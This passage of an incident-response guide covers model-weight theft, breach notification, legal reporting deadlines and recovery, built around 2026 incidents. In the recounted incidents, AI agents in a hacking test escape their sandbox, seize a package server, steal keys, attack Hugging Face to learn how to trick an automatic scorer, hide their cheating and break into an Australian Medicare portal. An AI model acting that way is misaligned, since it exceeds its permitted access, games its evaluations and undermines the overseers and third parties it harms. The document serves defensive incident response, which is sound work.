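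### Stolen prompts, retrieval data and keys

Responders should deal with stolen keys first, because a thief can use them immediately. If there are many, responders should start with those that can create other credentials. The 956 secrets that agents read at OpenAI included master keys for the package server. Responders should then check how each key has been used since the day it could first have leaked.

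Contractors at companies that label Anthropic's training data exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic ended their access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outsider in April 2026, but the route had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Because the contractors could use the model without having its weights, responders should review what people did with a stolen key as well as what they copied.

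A stolen system prompt is usually less serious, since persistent users can often get a model to reveal its prompt. The company should remove any passwords or internal addresses from the prompt and assume that attackers know its rules. The theft of retrieval data is an ordinary data breach, except that responders should also list the search index among the losses, because it stores numerical versions of the documents from which a thief may be able to reconstruct part of the text.

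### OpenAI's weight lockdown in July 2026

OpenAI had to secure a family of models after the Hugging Face intrusion because one of them had driven the attack. After the shutdowns described in the previous section, OpenAI moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations in its research systems, and began changing the encryption keys. It now decides for each use whether a model may run again and under what restrictions.

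The order was sensible because, if the company had changed the keys while copies remained in the old locations, anyone who could still reach those copies might have kept using them. Shutting the models down first also removed the unencrypted weights from the memory of the machines running them.

The weak point was the inventory, because the checkpoint that OpenAI shut down on 29 July had stayed in use for six days after staff reported that all work with the model family had stopped. It was probably overlooked because it had so little traffic. The error seems to have had no serious consequences, but this checkpoint would have been the best target for an intruder trying to steal a copy.

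*Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that companies list all their internal models, including several kinds that staff may not think of as products:

- versions without safety training, which companies use in tests
- model organisms
- versions with extra ability or fewer restrictions in fields such as hacking
- models that monitor other models or help with research

It praises Anthropic for publishing something of this kind in February 2026, but notes that the company grouped its models under product names. That is enough to assess risk in general. To shut down a model family, however, a responder needs an entry for every checkpoint, with its hash, the model it came from, where each copy is, which key encrypts it and which machines are running it.

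Staff will forget to update such a list, so the storage system should add an entry whenever a program saves a checkpoint. The company should also regularly compare the list with what its chips are running. Such a comparison could have found OpenAI's missing checkpoint on 23 July.

### Statements that nobody took the weights

After a break-in, AI companies usually reassure the public that the weights are safe. The statement "we found no evidence of access" can be true even if nobody looked very hard. "The intruder did not access the weights" is a much stronger claim. To support it, a company needs either proof that the intruder had no route to the weights or complete logs for every place that held the weights, covering the whole intrusion and stored where the intruder could not change them.

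Finding no evidence of theft is more reassuring when the search was likely to detect a theft. Suppose responders initially think there is a 10% chance that the intruder copied the weights. A search that finds nothing lowers that chance to about 1% if it would detect 90% of such thefts, but only to about 7% if it would detect 30%.

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours through flaws in other companies' business software. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said Cathedral did not reach source code or weights. Anthropic switched off the affected services until their makers had confirmed repairs,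 according to Inc. Russia's summary of the Washington Post's report.

Anthropic's statement about the weights is probably true. Cathedral sells cybersecurity and would have had good reason to publicise access to the weights, but they are not among the things it reportedly reached. However, Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of not disclosing all its activity, so Anthropic must be relying mainly on its own logs. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, which implies that it did not flag all of it.

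Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that Anthropic also has no sign that anyone else used the same flaws. This is weaker than ruling it out, since any such intruders would have tried harder to hide than Cathedral did. Outsiders can't tell how reliable this finding is without knowing how long the flaws existed and how far back the logs go.

OpenAI worded its statement more carefully the same month. On 30 September, a team that searches its offices for surveillance equipment found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested an engineer on 9 October on a charge of trying to intercept conversations. He later pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese outlet Ifeng. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) quotes the company as saying it then had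 "no indications of this individual inappropriately accessing or exfiltrating model weights".

The words "at this time" in OpenAI's statement allow for later findings, and "inappropriately" leaves open whether the engineer's job gave him legitimate access. He joined OpenAI in July 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026), so a full check would cover about 15 months of logs. OpenAI made the statement 13 days after finding the device, which was too soon to responsibly say more.

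Neither company's reassurance covers design knowledge, which the intruders were best placed to take. A microphone in a conference room can record people explaining how they train a model, though it cannot copy the weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for RAND, that a company can gather its weights on a few secure servers, whereas design knowledge is spread across code, messages and people's memories. A hacker who broke into OpenAI in early 2023 took details of its models' design from a staff discussion forum but did not enter the systems where the company builds and keeps its models, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). OpenAI told its employees and board but not the public.

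### RAND's security levels and where the companies stand

A search that finds nothing also proves less if the attacker may be skilled, because skilled intruders leave fewer traces. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), an earlier RAND study, defines five security levels according to the kinds of attackers each should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
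|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Opportunists, such as ransomware gangs looking for easy victims |
| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in most of their standard operations |
| 5 | The best of those agencies, in most of their top-priority operations |

Outside estimates of companies' security levels have risen slowly. The director of Palisade Research, who had worked on security at Anthropic, guessed in February 2024 that most leading companies were between levels 2 and 3. In May 2025 Thiergart thought most were finishing level 2 and moving firmly towards level 3, with some far behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly level 3 in mid-2026. These are informed guesses, not audits, and they come from people who want companies to do more. But they are consistent with Anthropic's description of its 2025 protections, which it designed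 to keep weights from non-state attackers.

The October events are consistent with a rating of level 3 for weights. OpenAI's search team found the device within days of its installation, and Cathedral did not reach Anthropic's weights. But the events suggest that the companies protect their design knowledge less well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rate the two separately, and think a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its knowledge. That choice looks risky when theft of the knowledge could save a competitor years of work.

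Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting design knowledge at levels 4 and 5 would require isolated offices, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel. Some measures may be impossible without a government's help. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built test versions and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. In late November its chief executive, Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security.

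Until companies reach those levels, responders should be quicker to assume theft when the evidence points to a state. If a criminal gang broke in and a thorough search found no copying, the company can reasonably act as if its weights are safe. But if a state agency had enough time on the machines storing the weights to copy them, the company should prepare as if they were stolen, even if the logs show no copying. It should strengthen its filters, warn the authorities and replace the keys.

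## Informing users, affected companies and authorities

An attacked company has to start telling people before it fully understands the attack. Customers may need to replace their keys, and the same intruder may be inside other companies that have noticed nothing. Some authorities expect a first report within a day.

### What a status page can and cannot do

A status page saves customers from looking for a fault in their own systems when the provider's service is down. It has to stay up when the service fails, so it needs its own host, domain name and logins. When Amazon's S3 storage service failed on 28 February 2017, Amazon could not update its status page for two hours because the editing tool depended on S3. A separately hosted status page can still fail, as Cloudflare's did in 2025, so the provider should also keep a mailing list with another supplier.

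Separate logins matter most during an attack, because an intruder who controls the staff login system could post a false all-clear or a link to a fake page that asks customers for their keys. The few people allowed to post should use accounts that don't depend on that system.

Most status pages offer the same labels: operational, degraded performance, partial outage, major outage and maintenance. These all describe availability, so none fits a theft of model weights. Customers need to know what to do, so adding a label such as "compromised" would not help much. The company should publish security notices on a separate page and link to it from the status page.

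An intruder who reads a notice about "unusual access to storage" may hurry or switch accounts. Until responders have cut the intruder off, the status page should describe only what customers can notice, such as slow replies. The company should not invent a cause such as planned maintenance, because customers will stop trusting the page once the truth comes out. But if customers must act immediately to protect themselves, the company should tell them, even though this warns the intruder.

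### Messages for the first day, week and month

Suppose that early on Monday 7 December 2026, a thief uses a stolen key to copy a company's model weights and a file of stored prompts. Responders block the key within the hour. The company could send these messages.

| When | Known | Unknown | Advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | Someone used a stolen key to copy one of our models. We have blocked the key, and the service is running. | Whether the thief took customers' data | As a precaution, replace your API keys. We will post again by 18:00 tomorrow. |
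| First week | The thief also copied prompts that some European users sent in November. We have written to each of them. The stolen model is good at finding software flaws. | Who has the model, and whether they have passed it on | Change any password you typed into a prompt. Install security updates sooner than usual. |
| First month | How the thief got the key, what they reached, what we have changed, and which of our earlier statements were wrong | Where the copies are. We cannot recall them. | Search your logs for the attached addresses and file hashes. |

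The company should give each update at the time it promised, even if it has nothing new to report, because customers who hear nothing will assume the worst. Before it publishes the details, it should also write to the people whose data was stolen.

Hugging Face mostly followed this pattern in its notice of 16 July 2026. The company reported that an intruder had accessed some internal datasets and service credentials, said it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data, and advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, considers this the right level of certainty for a first notice. Dubach also warns against reading too much into limited findings, so a notice should name the records staff checked and the period those records cover.

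### The legal duties to report

The table lists the main American and EU rules as of December 2026. Lawyers should confirm the dates before anyone copies them into a playbook, because several are still changing.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk AI system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days after the provider becomes aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The market surveillance authority where it happened | Originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, was drafted to postpone the high-risk rules it depends on to December 2027 or later |
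| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A serious cybersecurity breach involving a model with systemic risk, expressly including theft of weights | 5 days after becoming aware; other kinds of incident have 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Voluntary, but the AI Act has required developers of such models to report serious incidents without undue delay since August 2025 |
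| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware; without undue delay for the people affected if the risk is high | The data protection authority; the people affected | In force. The European Commission has proposed 96 hours and a higher threshold |
| NIS2, Article 23 | A significant incident at an organisation in a covered sector, such as cloud hosting | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month after that | The national response team or authority | Applies through national laws, some of which came late |
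| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
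| US securities rules, Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors in a listed company | 4 business days after the company decides that it does | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in a public filing | In force since December 2023 |
| CIRCIA, the US law on critical infrastructure | A substantial cyber incident at a covered organisation; a ransom payment | 72 hours after reasonably believing it occurred; 24 hours after paying | CISA | Binding only once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for issuing it |

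The two state laws mostly don't cover weight theft. In the text published by the New York State Senate, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. California has the same condition. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law on 29 September 2025, and New York later copied several of its definitions. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, identifies the deadlines as a marked difference between the two laws.

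Developers can't put off New York's 72-hour reporting deadline by avoiding a formal decision that an incident has occurred. According to the reporting section published by the New York State Senate, the 72 hours can start either when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The law is not yet in force. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, checked on 24 October 2026, gives 1 January 2027 as the starting date of a neighbouring section.

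Both states also cover a model that deceives its developer. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the model must use deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In July, OpenAI's agents worked to conceal their cheating in a test of hacking, not of deception, so the exception for tests probably would not have applied. The developer, which has an obvious interest in the answer, is the first to judge whether the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

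The public may never see a particular report. California officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but according to the copy of the law at Counsel Stack, they must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. The state's first annual report on these incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

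Authorities can also ask questions when no rule requires a report. In August 2026, attorneys general from 15 states wrote to OpenAI asking for more details about the Hugging Face intrusion, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, CyberScoop reported.

### Which deadlines a weight theft sets running

Suppose the company in the imagined theft of 7 December is listed on an American stock exchange, has signed the EU code and sells access to its models from its own cloud, and that nobody has been hurt. On Monday at 09:00 its responders confirm that the weights were stolen. On Tuesday at 15:00 they find that the thief also took the European users' prompts. On Thursday the directors conclude that the theft matters to investors.

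| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Confirming the theft, Monday 09:00 | Early warning by Tuesday 8 December, 09:00; notification by Thursday 10 December, 09:00; final report by about 10 January |
| EU code of practice | Confirming the theft, Monday 09:00 | Saturday 12 December |
| GDPR | Finding that the thief took personal data, Tuesday 15:00 | Friday 11 December, 15:00 |
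| SEC | The directors' decision, Thursday | Wednesday 16 December |
| SB 53 | Nothing, because nobody has been hurt | None |
| RAISE Act | Nothing, for the same reason, and the law is not yet in force | None |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Nothing, because no high-risk system has caused serious harm | None |
| CIRCIA | Nothing, unless the final rule is in force and covers the company | Otherwise Thursday 10 December, 09:00 |

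The NIS2 entry applies only if the company counts as a cloud provider and the incident counts as significant. A 2024 EU regulation treats an incident at a cloud provider as significant if it could lead to the theft of trade secrets. A company's secret weights would normally count as trade secrets.

Responders should record when they establish each fact, since the GDPR clock in this example starts 30 hours after the NIS2 clock. They should file without waiting for complete answers, because the GDPR lets a company supply information in stages and the SEC does not require technical details that would hinder the response.

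If the thief had taken no prompts and the company were unlisted and sold no cloud services, only the EU code would apply. Under the rules in the table, an American company like this with no European business could have its weights stolen without having to tell any government. This gap is serious because the people whom thieves might attack with the stolen model have no other way to learn of the theft.

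If criminals used the stolen model to injure somebody months later, in March 2027, the company would then have 15 days to report to California and 72 hours to report to New York.

### How two companies investigated the same intrusion

Until 20 July 2026, Hugging Face was investigating an attack by unknown agents while OpenAI had the evidence of whose they were.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
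| 16 July | Publishes its notice without knowing which model drove the attack | Has not connected its own agents with the attack |
| 17 July | Hears from OpenAI, one of its customers | Asks whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Has already contained the attack | Receives an alert about its own systems and sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had left in an outside storage account |

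OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to get those credentials cancelled. Hugging Face's answer suggested that both companies might be looking at the same theft. Hugging Face then reported that it had found the same storage account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. The hostname was much stronger evidence than one matching credential, which could have been a coincidence because the agents had found some of their credentials in public places where other thieves could find them too.

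Willison, drawing on OpenAI's talk at Black Hat, dates the first contact to 16 July instead of 17 July. In both accounts, OpenAI first approached Hugging Face as a possible victim.

Reporting to the police early, as Hugging Face did, keeps more options open. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

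### What earlier sharing would have needed

Hugging Face's notice of 16 July contained no indicators of compromise, although the company's analysis agents had extracted some. If Hugging Face had already found the hostname and sent it to OpenAI on 17 July, OpenAI could have recognised its own server two days before agents read its 956 stored secrets. Neither company has said when the hostname was found, so Hugging Face may not have had it by then.

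Publishing everything would have been a mistake, since some indicators can harm people who did nothing wrong.

| Indicator | Danger in publishing it | Safer way to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Hostname of a server the attack came through | The owner may be another victim | Send it privately to the owner |
| Name of the storage account | It belonged to a user whose password had leaked | Send it to the storage company |
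| Stolen credentials | Readers could use any that still work | Cancel them, then share their hashes |
| Hashes of the attack files | Very little | Publish them |

Two companies can compare the hashes of stolen credentials without revealing the credentials. This works well for long random keys but is unsafe for short passwords, because anyone who has the hash can test millions of guesses against it.

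Sharing information also requires a contact who can act on it. A customer's question about its data may go to support staff who have no access to the attack logs. AI companies should exchange the phone numbers of their on-call security teams in advance and agree on who may see each message. Many response teams use the Traffic Light Protocol for this. Its "red" label restricts a message to the people who receive it, and "clear" allows publication. If the indicators are sent in a standard format such as STIX, the recipient's software can search for them automatically.

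A company that receives a notice also has to consider that it may be the source of the incident. Hugging Face's notice described agents that seemed to be built on a security-research tool and ran in many short-lived sandboxes. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had found that agents in a hacking test had taken over its package server. Someone who knew about both could have searched OpenAI's records for traffic to Hugging Face on 17 July, but OpenAI thought it had fixed the server.

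The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, so by 16 July the risk of warning an active attacker was a weak objection to early sharing.

### Notice to JFrog and the other services

On 6 July, the day after OpenAI found that agents controlled its package server, it told the software company JFrog about a flaw in Artifactory, the program that ran the server. OpenAI's policy on such notices, *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, covers flaws that the company discovers while using other companies' software.

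The agents found more flaws, which OpenAI also reported. JFrog fixed nine flaws on 27 July, eight of them credited to OpenAI's researchers, according to noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* (2026). If the flaw reported on 6 July was among them, other companies that run Artifactory on their own machines waited 21 days for the fix.

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) presents this as a success and adds that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. The system can only have been patched against the flaws known at the time, because agents escaped through another one on 8 July. JFrog also warns that a supplier who sits on a reported flaw for weeks is helping attackers. Three weeks may still be reasonable for testing nine fixes, but it is a weak standard for speed.

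OpenAI did not name Artifactory in its first public statement on 21 July. It did so on 28 July, a day after the fix. Waiting was right, because naming the program earlier would have shown attackers where to look while its users had no protection. JFrog updates the software for its cloud customers, but it had to tell everyone else to install the new version.

The agents had also used accounts at other companies. In its update of 28 July, OpenAI counted four accounts on four services in the Hugging Face incident and promised to continue notifying the services' owners directly. Notifying the owners is the practical choice because only they know how to reach the people behind the accounts.

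### Corrections to the public accounts

Both companies' accounts changed as they and outside researchers learned more.

| Early version | Later version |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face was still checking whether the attack affected customers' data (16 July) | The agents had accessed five customer datasets that seemed connected with the hacking tests (27 July) |
| Hugging Face's report left room to think that agents had hacked the cloud company Modal | They had entered through an unsecured application that a Modal customer ran, and Modal's own systems were not compromised (29 July) |
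| OpenAI described one of the models as "pre-release" (21 July) | It was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release (28 July) |
| The agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to their test | They could already produce answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it (26 August) |

Hugging Face had been careful to say in its first notice that the question was open, so the first correction, which Schneier on Security quotes, did not require it to retract anything.

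It handled the correction about Modal less well. Forlini reports that the company quietly changed its post, so anyone who had read the earlier version would not have known about the correction. Modal's customers had reason to worry in the meantime. OpenAI put dated updates at the top of its statement, which is better practice. A correction should also quote the wording it replaces.

METR and Redwood Research corrected the account of the motive, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The correction matters to other companies because agents trying to hide how they got an answer may attack whatever is used to check it, including logs. OpenAI could not easily have known the motive in July, because researchers needed weeks to study about 1,300 agent transcripts. A first statement should describe what the intruder did and leave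 the motive open.

In its first statement, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This was misleading, though not clearly false, because it was true of the activity in OpenAI's own network but not of the attack on Hugging Face. By 26 August, OpenAI was opening its summary by acknowledging that its models had compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

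### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a public statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's health insurance programme. The portal held aggregate figures, and there is no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. The government learned of the break-in 83 days later.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, in a review of billions of past test and training runs, but did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September. The 54 days before 12 August were a failure of monitoring. The 29-day wait that followed is harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew by then that its agent had found a way into a government server, and anyone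 else who found the flaw could have used it. A 72-hour rule would have required OpenAI to report no later than 15 August.

The email was fairly informative. It explained that the model could make the server carry out instructions without a password, listed what the model had read, and offered a briefing. But it described the matter as a "security vulnerability" and went to a mailbox for tips from the public. Nobody at Services Australia looked at it for more than 35 hours, and staff then spent several days confirming the flaw.

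The agency told the national cyber security centre about the breach on 15 September, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and the prime minister's office heard four days later. AP's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* reported that officials were not confident they knew what OpenAI's agent had done until the company briefed them on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two days later and called both the delay and the way notice was given unacceptable.

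The government caused some of the delay after 10 September, but OpenAI could have avoided most of the delay by phoning the national cyber security centre and saying first that its agent had broken into a government system. A company that finds its agent has broken into someone else's network should say so explicitly when it reports the incident.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report AI breaches, and acknowledged that notifying was at their discretion, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review and said they included mandatory reporting. But the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), only asks the government to "consider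 mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting".

The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cyber incidents rapidly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. The most important detail will be when the reporting deadline starts. Companies could miss a deadline that ran from the break-in without knowing that anything had happened. If the deadline ran from discovery instead, a company that monitors its agents poorly could report months after the break-in and still comply, so the law would also need to require adequate monitoring.

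## Restoring the service and reviewing the response

After responders contain an attack, the flaw that let the attacker in may still be unfixed, and the attacker may have left accounts, programs or copied keys behind. In July 2026 OpenAI put its compromised package server back into use within hours, and agents got past it again within two days.

### From containment to normal service

1. Remove the cause. Responders close every route they have found and delete the accounts and programs the attacker added. If the company's own model caused the incident, the model and the task it was working on are also part of the cause.
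2. Rebuild from clean images. An image is a stored copy of a machine's software, from which engineers create new machines. It is clean if it predates the first sign of the intruder, or if engineers have built it afresh from checked code. They should start with the login system, the key store and the package server, because all the other machines trust them. Copying model weights can take up most of the time. If 50 servers share a connection of 10 gigabits per second, loading a 1-terabyte model onto all of them takes about 11 hours.
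3. Replace every secret the attacker could have read, including those that nobody has seen the attacker use. At Hugging Face, a single stored object exposed 136 keys, according to Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*. Staff should create the new secrets on rebuilt machines, because an intruder who is still on an old one could read them too.
4. Test the repair. Microsoft recommends checking a fix under varied conditions, so testers should repeat the original attack with many variations. If agents caused the incident, testers should run the same agents against a copy of the rebuilt system that has no real connection to anything else.
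5. Return in stages. A customer service could start with the company's own staff, then take 1%, 10% and finally all of its traffic.
6. Keep watching, and set the conditions for stopping in advance.

The people who approve each stage need evidence that they can check.

| Stage | Evidence | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cause | A list of every known route and account, with a failed attempt to use each one | Incident commander |
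| Rebuild | Hashes of the images and weights that match the approved list | Head of infrastructure |
| Replace secrets | The old keys no longer work, and the inventory has no gaps | Head of security |
| Test | Written results from someone who did not build the repair | Head of security |
| Reopen | All of the above | The commander for an evaluation; the commander and the head of training for a training run; the commander and an executive for a customer service |
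| End the watch | The conditions set in advance | The commander and someone who gains nothing from an early finish |

In its August report, OpenAI said it still had to clarify who was responsible for certain decisions, including approving restoration. That suggests this responsibility was unclear in July.

### OpenAI's recovery of 5 to 8 July 2026

OpenAI opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and had a rebuilt package server running at 01:16 the next morning, 5 hours and 26 minutes later. Research jobs needed the server to install software, so the company had good reason to hurry. It removed a login that many jobs had shared and blocked the weaknesses it had identified. On 7 July it resumed its hacking tests, and at 00:06 on 8 July agents reached the internet through a different flaw. By 16:01 that day they also had a new message board, in a form that the company had not anticipated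 when it made the repairs.

OpenAI had closed one route, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for others. ExploitGym, the hacking test, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, according to OpenAI. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The test still included them when it resumed, so agents again had problems they could not solve by the intended method. Some agents also ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board and the unintended internet access existed, and rebuilding a server could not remove what that model had learned.

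On 6 July, OpenAI's leaders did not yet understand the significance of the message board, so they could not have made this whole diagnosis. But they knew that agents in a hacking test had taken administrator-level control of a shared server. They could have restored the server for ordinary research and left the hacking tests off.

A watch period would have given OpenAI another chance. It could have required 72 hours without any attempt to reach an outside address, successful or not, before the tests resumed. The three failed attempts at 12:56 on 6 July would then have restarted the 72 hours and delayed the tests until at least 12:56 on 9 July. Waiting alone would not have made the tests safe, because the agents needed at most about a day of renewed testing to get out. The watch should therefore end with a small trial of the same workload, under close supervision and without a real route to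 the internet.

The second error involved material left in the server's cache. The signing key that agents stole on 13 July ended up in a part of the cache that anyone on the network could read without logging in, along with the means of decrypting it and code for forging tokens. On 19 July, agents from a different model found all this and used it to make themselves administrators.

The clean-up of 6 July could not have removed a key that agents stole a week later. However, the stolen material lay in a shared cache for six days, and a daily search for keys in places that agents could write to might have found it. OpenAI points out that the agents did not need to leave a hidden program on the server, because they could create new administrator credentials at any time. A search for malicious programs could therefore have found nothing while the agents could still regain access.

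OpenAI was much more thorough after 20 July. It reinstalled the machines it knew were compromised and began a full rebuild of the affected cluster, its database and its storage. It also required every job in that research environment to run inside a small virtual machine, which separates the job from the computer underneath. Even lower-risk hacking tests needed a new decision before they could resume. The company is also developing tools that use its own models to attack its research environment regularly. Such a test on 6 July might have exposed the second flaw, though agents may miss a flaw in a test and still find it later.

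### What Hugging Face rebuilt

Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean images, according to Lee's article for SANS. Lee co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem, which Hugging Face's responders reviewed. The figure should be treated as a rough indication, because Lee does not say whether it refers to machines, clusters or computing capacity, and it does not appear in the alliance's announcement of the post-mortem or in Hugging Face's notice of 16 July.

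Lee's explanation is that responders could not tell the test code that agents had scattered around from real rootkits. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) describes rebuilding the core clusters as an additional precaution. Another good reason to rebuild was that, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, the agents had set up privileged programs on 11 servers so that new copies would start when someone deleted the old ones.

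The arithmetic also favours rebuilding. Suppose an intruder has left something on 30 machines, and an inspection finds it on any one machine 95% of the time. The chance that inspectors miss at least one is:

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

One missed machine may be enough for the intruder to return. Rebuilding all the suspect machines avoids this risk if the images are clean.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) recommends rebuilding from known-good images rather than reconstructing steps that the attacking agent may have hallucinated. That is sensible advice for restoring a service, but a company still has to find out how the attacker got in. OpenAI rebuilt its package server on 6 July, and agents found another flaw in it. If engineers save copies of the system before rebuilding it, investigators can work from those copies during the rebuild.

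Besides reinstalling software, Hugging Face closed both flaws in its dataset processing and stopped the processing machines from obtaining cloud credentials. It replaced a powerful credential shared by several clusters with a separate one for each. According to ZenML, it also replaced credentials for clusters that the agents had not directly entered, which was prudent because many of the stolen credentials had been hard to find in the logs. The company then inspected every code repository that the stolen tokens could reach, compared its published software with the expected versions and found no unauthorised changes.

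Little is known about how much staff time and downtime this work required. Hugging Face reported on 16 July that it had rebuilt the compromised machines, so the rebuild was finished within about three days of the agents' last recorded action. The company had only begun to replace secrets more broadly. Security staff had also shut down the vulnerable dataset service, and the company apologised for any disruption. It has not published how long that service was unavailable, how many staff hours the rebuild took or when everything was back to normal. Another company therefore can't use the case to estimate the staff time or downtime its own recovery would need.

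### How to review the response

The review should begin within days, while people still remember why they made each decision, and continue as the evidence improves. It needs a timeline in one time zone, with a source for every entry. Where sources conflict, the reviewers should resolve the conflict or report it. For example, OpenAI's two accounts of how it noticed the July outage imply different things about whether its monitoring worked.

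The reviewers then look for causes without blaming individuals. They ask what each person could see at the time and why the decision seemed reasonable. If they asked in the review of 7 July who had restarted the tests too early, staff would have a reason to keep quiet. Asking why a restart looked safe could reveal that nobody had told the leaders about the message board, or that a working server was the only condition for resuming.

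Critics of this approach fear that it lets managers escape responsibility. It can, if the review ends with general lessons. The remedy is to give every action one owner, a deadline and a test that shows whether it worked. A review of OpenAI's first recovery might produce actions like these:

| Finding | Action | Owner | Deadline | Proof that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests resumed without a watch period | Block restarts until two people have approved the evidence | Head of evaluations | Two weeks | The system refuses a trial request with one approval |
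| Key material stayed in a shared cache | Search shared storage for keys every day | Head of infrastructure | One week | The search finds a planted dummy key within a day |
| Leaders did not know about the message board | Send every report of agents communicating without permission to the on-call commander | Head of security | One week | A test report reaches the commander within 30 minutes |

OpenAI groups its planned changes under security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. The published plan doesn't name owners or give completion dates, although an internal version may. The Cloud Security Alliance sorts its advice to other companies into actions for this week, this month and this quarter, so those companies can tell when they are late.

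Someone outside the team should also check the recovery. METR and Redwood Research studied how OpenAI's models behaved between 26 June and 13 July, according to the dates beSpacific reproduces. That period is longer than the week Fortune reported, but it ends before agents reused the stolen key and before the second rebuild. Nobody has published an independent assessment of the second recovery.

### Time to detect, contain and recover

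Companies usually measure a response with three intervals:

- Time to detect runs from the attacker's first action in the company's systems until the company recognises an attack.
- Time to contain runs from that recognition until the attacker loses access.
- Time to recover runs from the loss of access until normal service returns.

The table shows them, calculated from the published times, which are all in UTC. It lists OpenAI's two compromises separately. The first recovery is measured from the opening of the incident, because OpenAI has not published when it took the server offline.

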